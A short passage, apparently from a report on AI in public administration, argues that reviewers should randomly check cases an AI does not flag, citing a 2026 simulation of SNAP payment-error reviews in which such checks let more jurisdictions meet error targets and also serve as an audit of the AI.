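People should therefore keep checking some of the work that an AI does not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, and assumes that the AI cannot detect some types of error. If the AI flagged every error it could detect and reviewers looked only at flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions would reach the target for payment errors. If the AI flagged just 60% of those errors but reviewers also examined unflagged cases, 25 would. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the reason for the difference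 is general. Flagging more of the errors an AI can detect does not expose the other kinds. If reviewers choose the unflagged cases at random and check them against reliable evidence, their reviews also serve as an audit of the AI.
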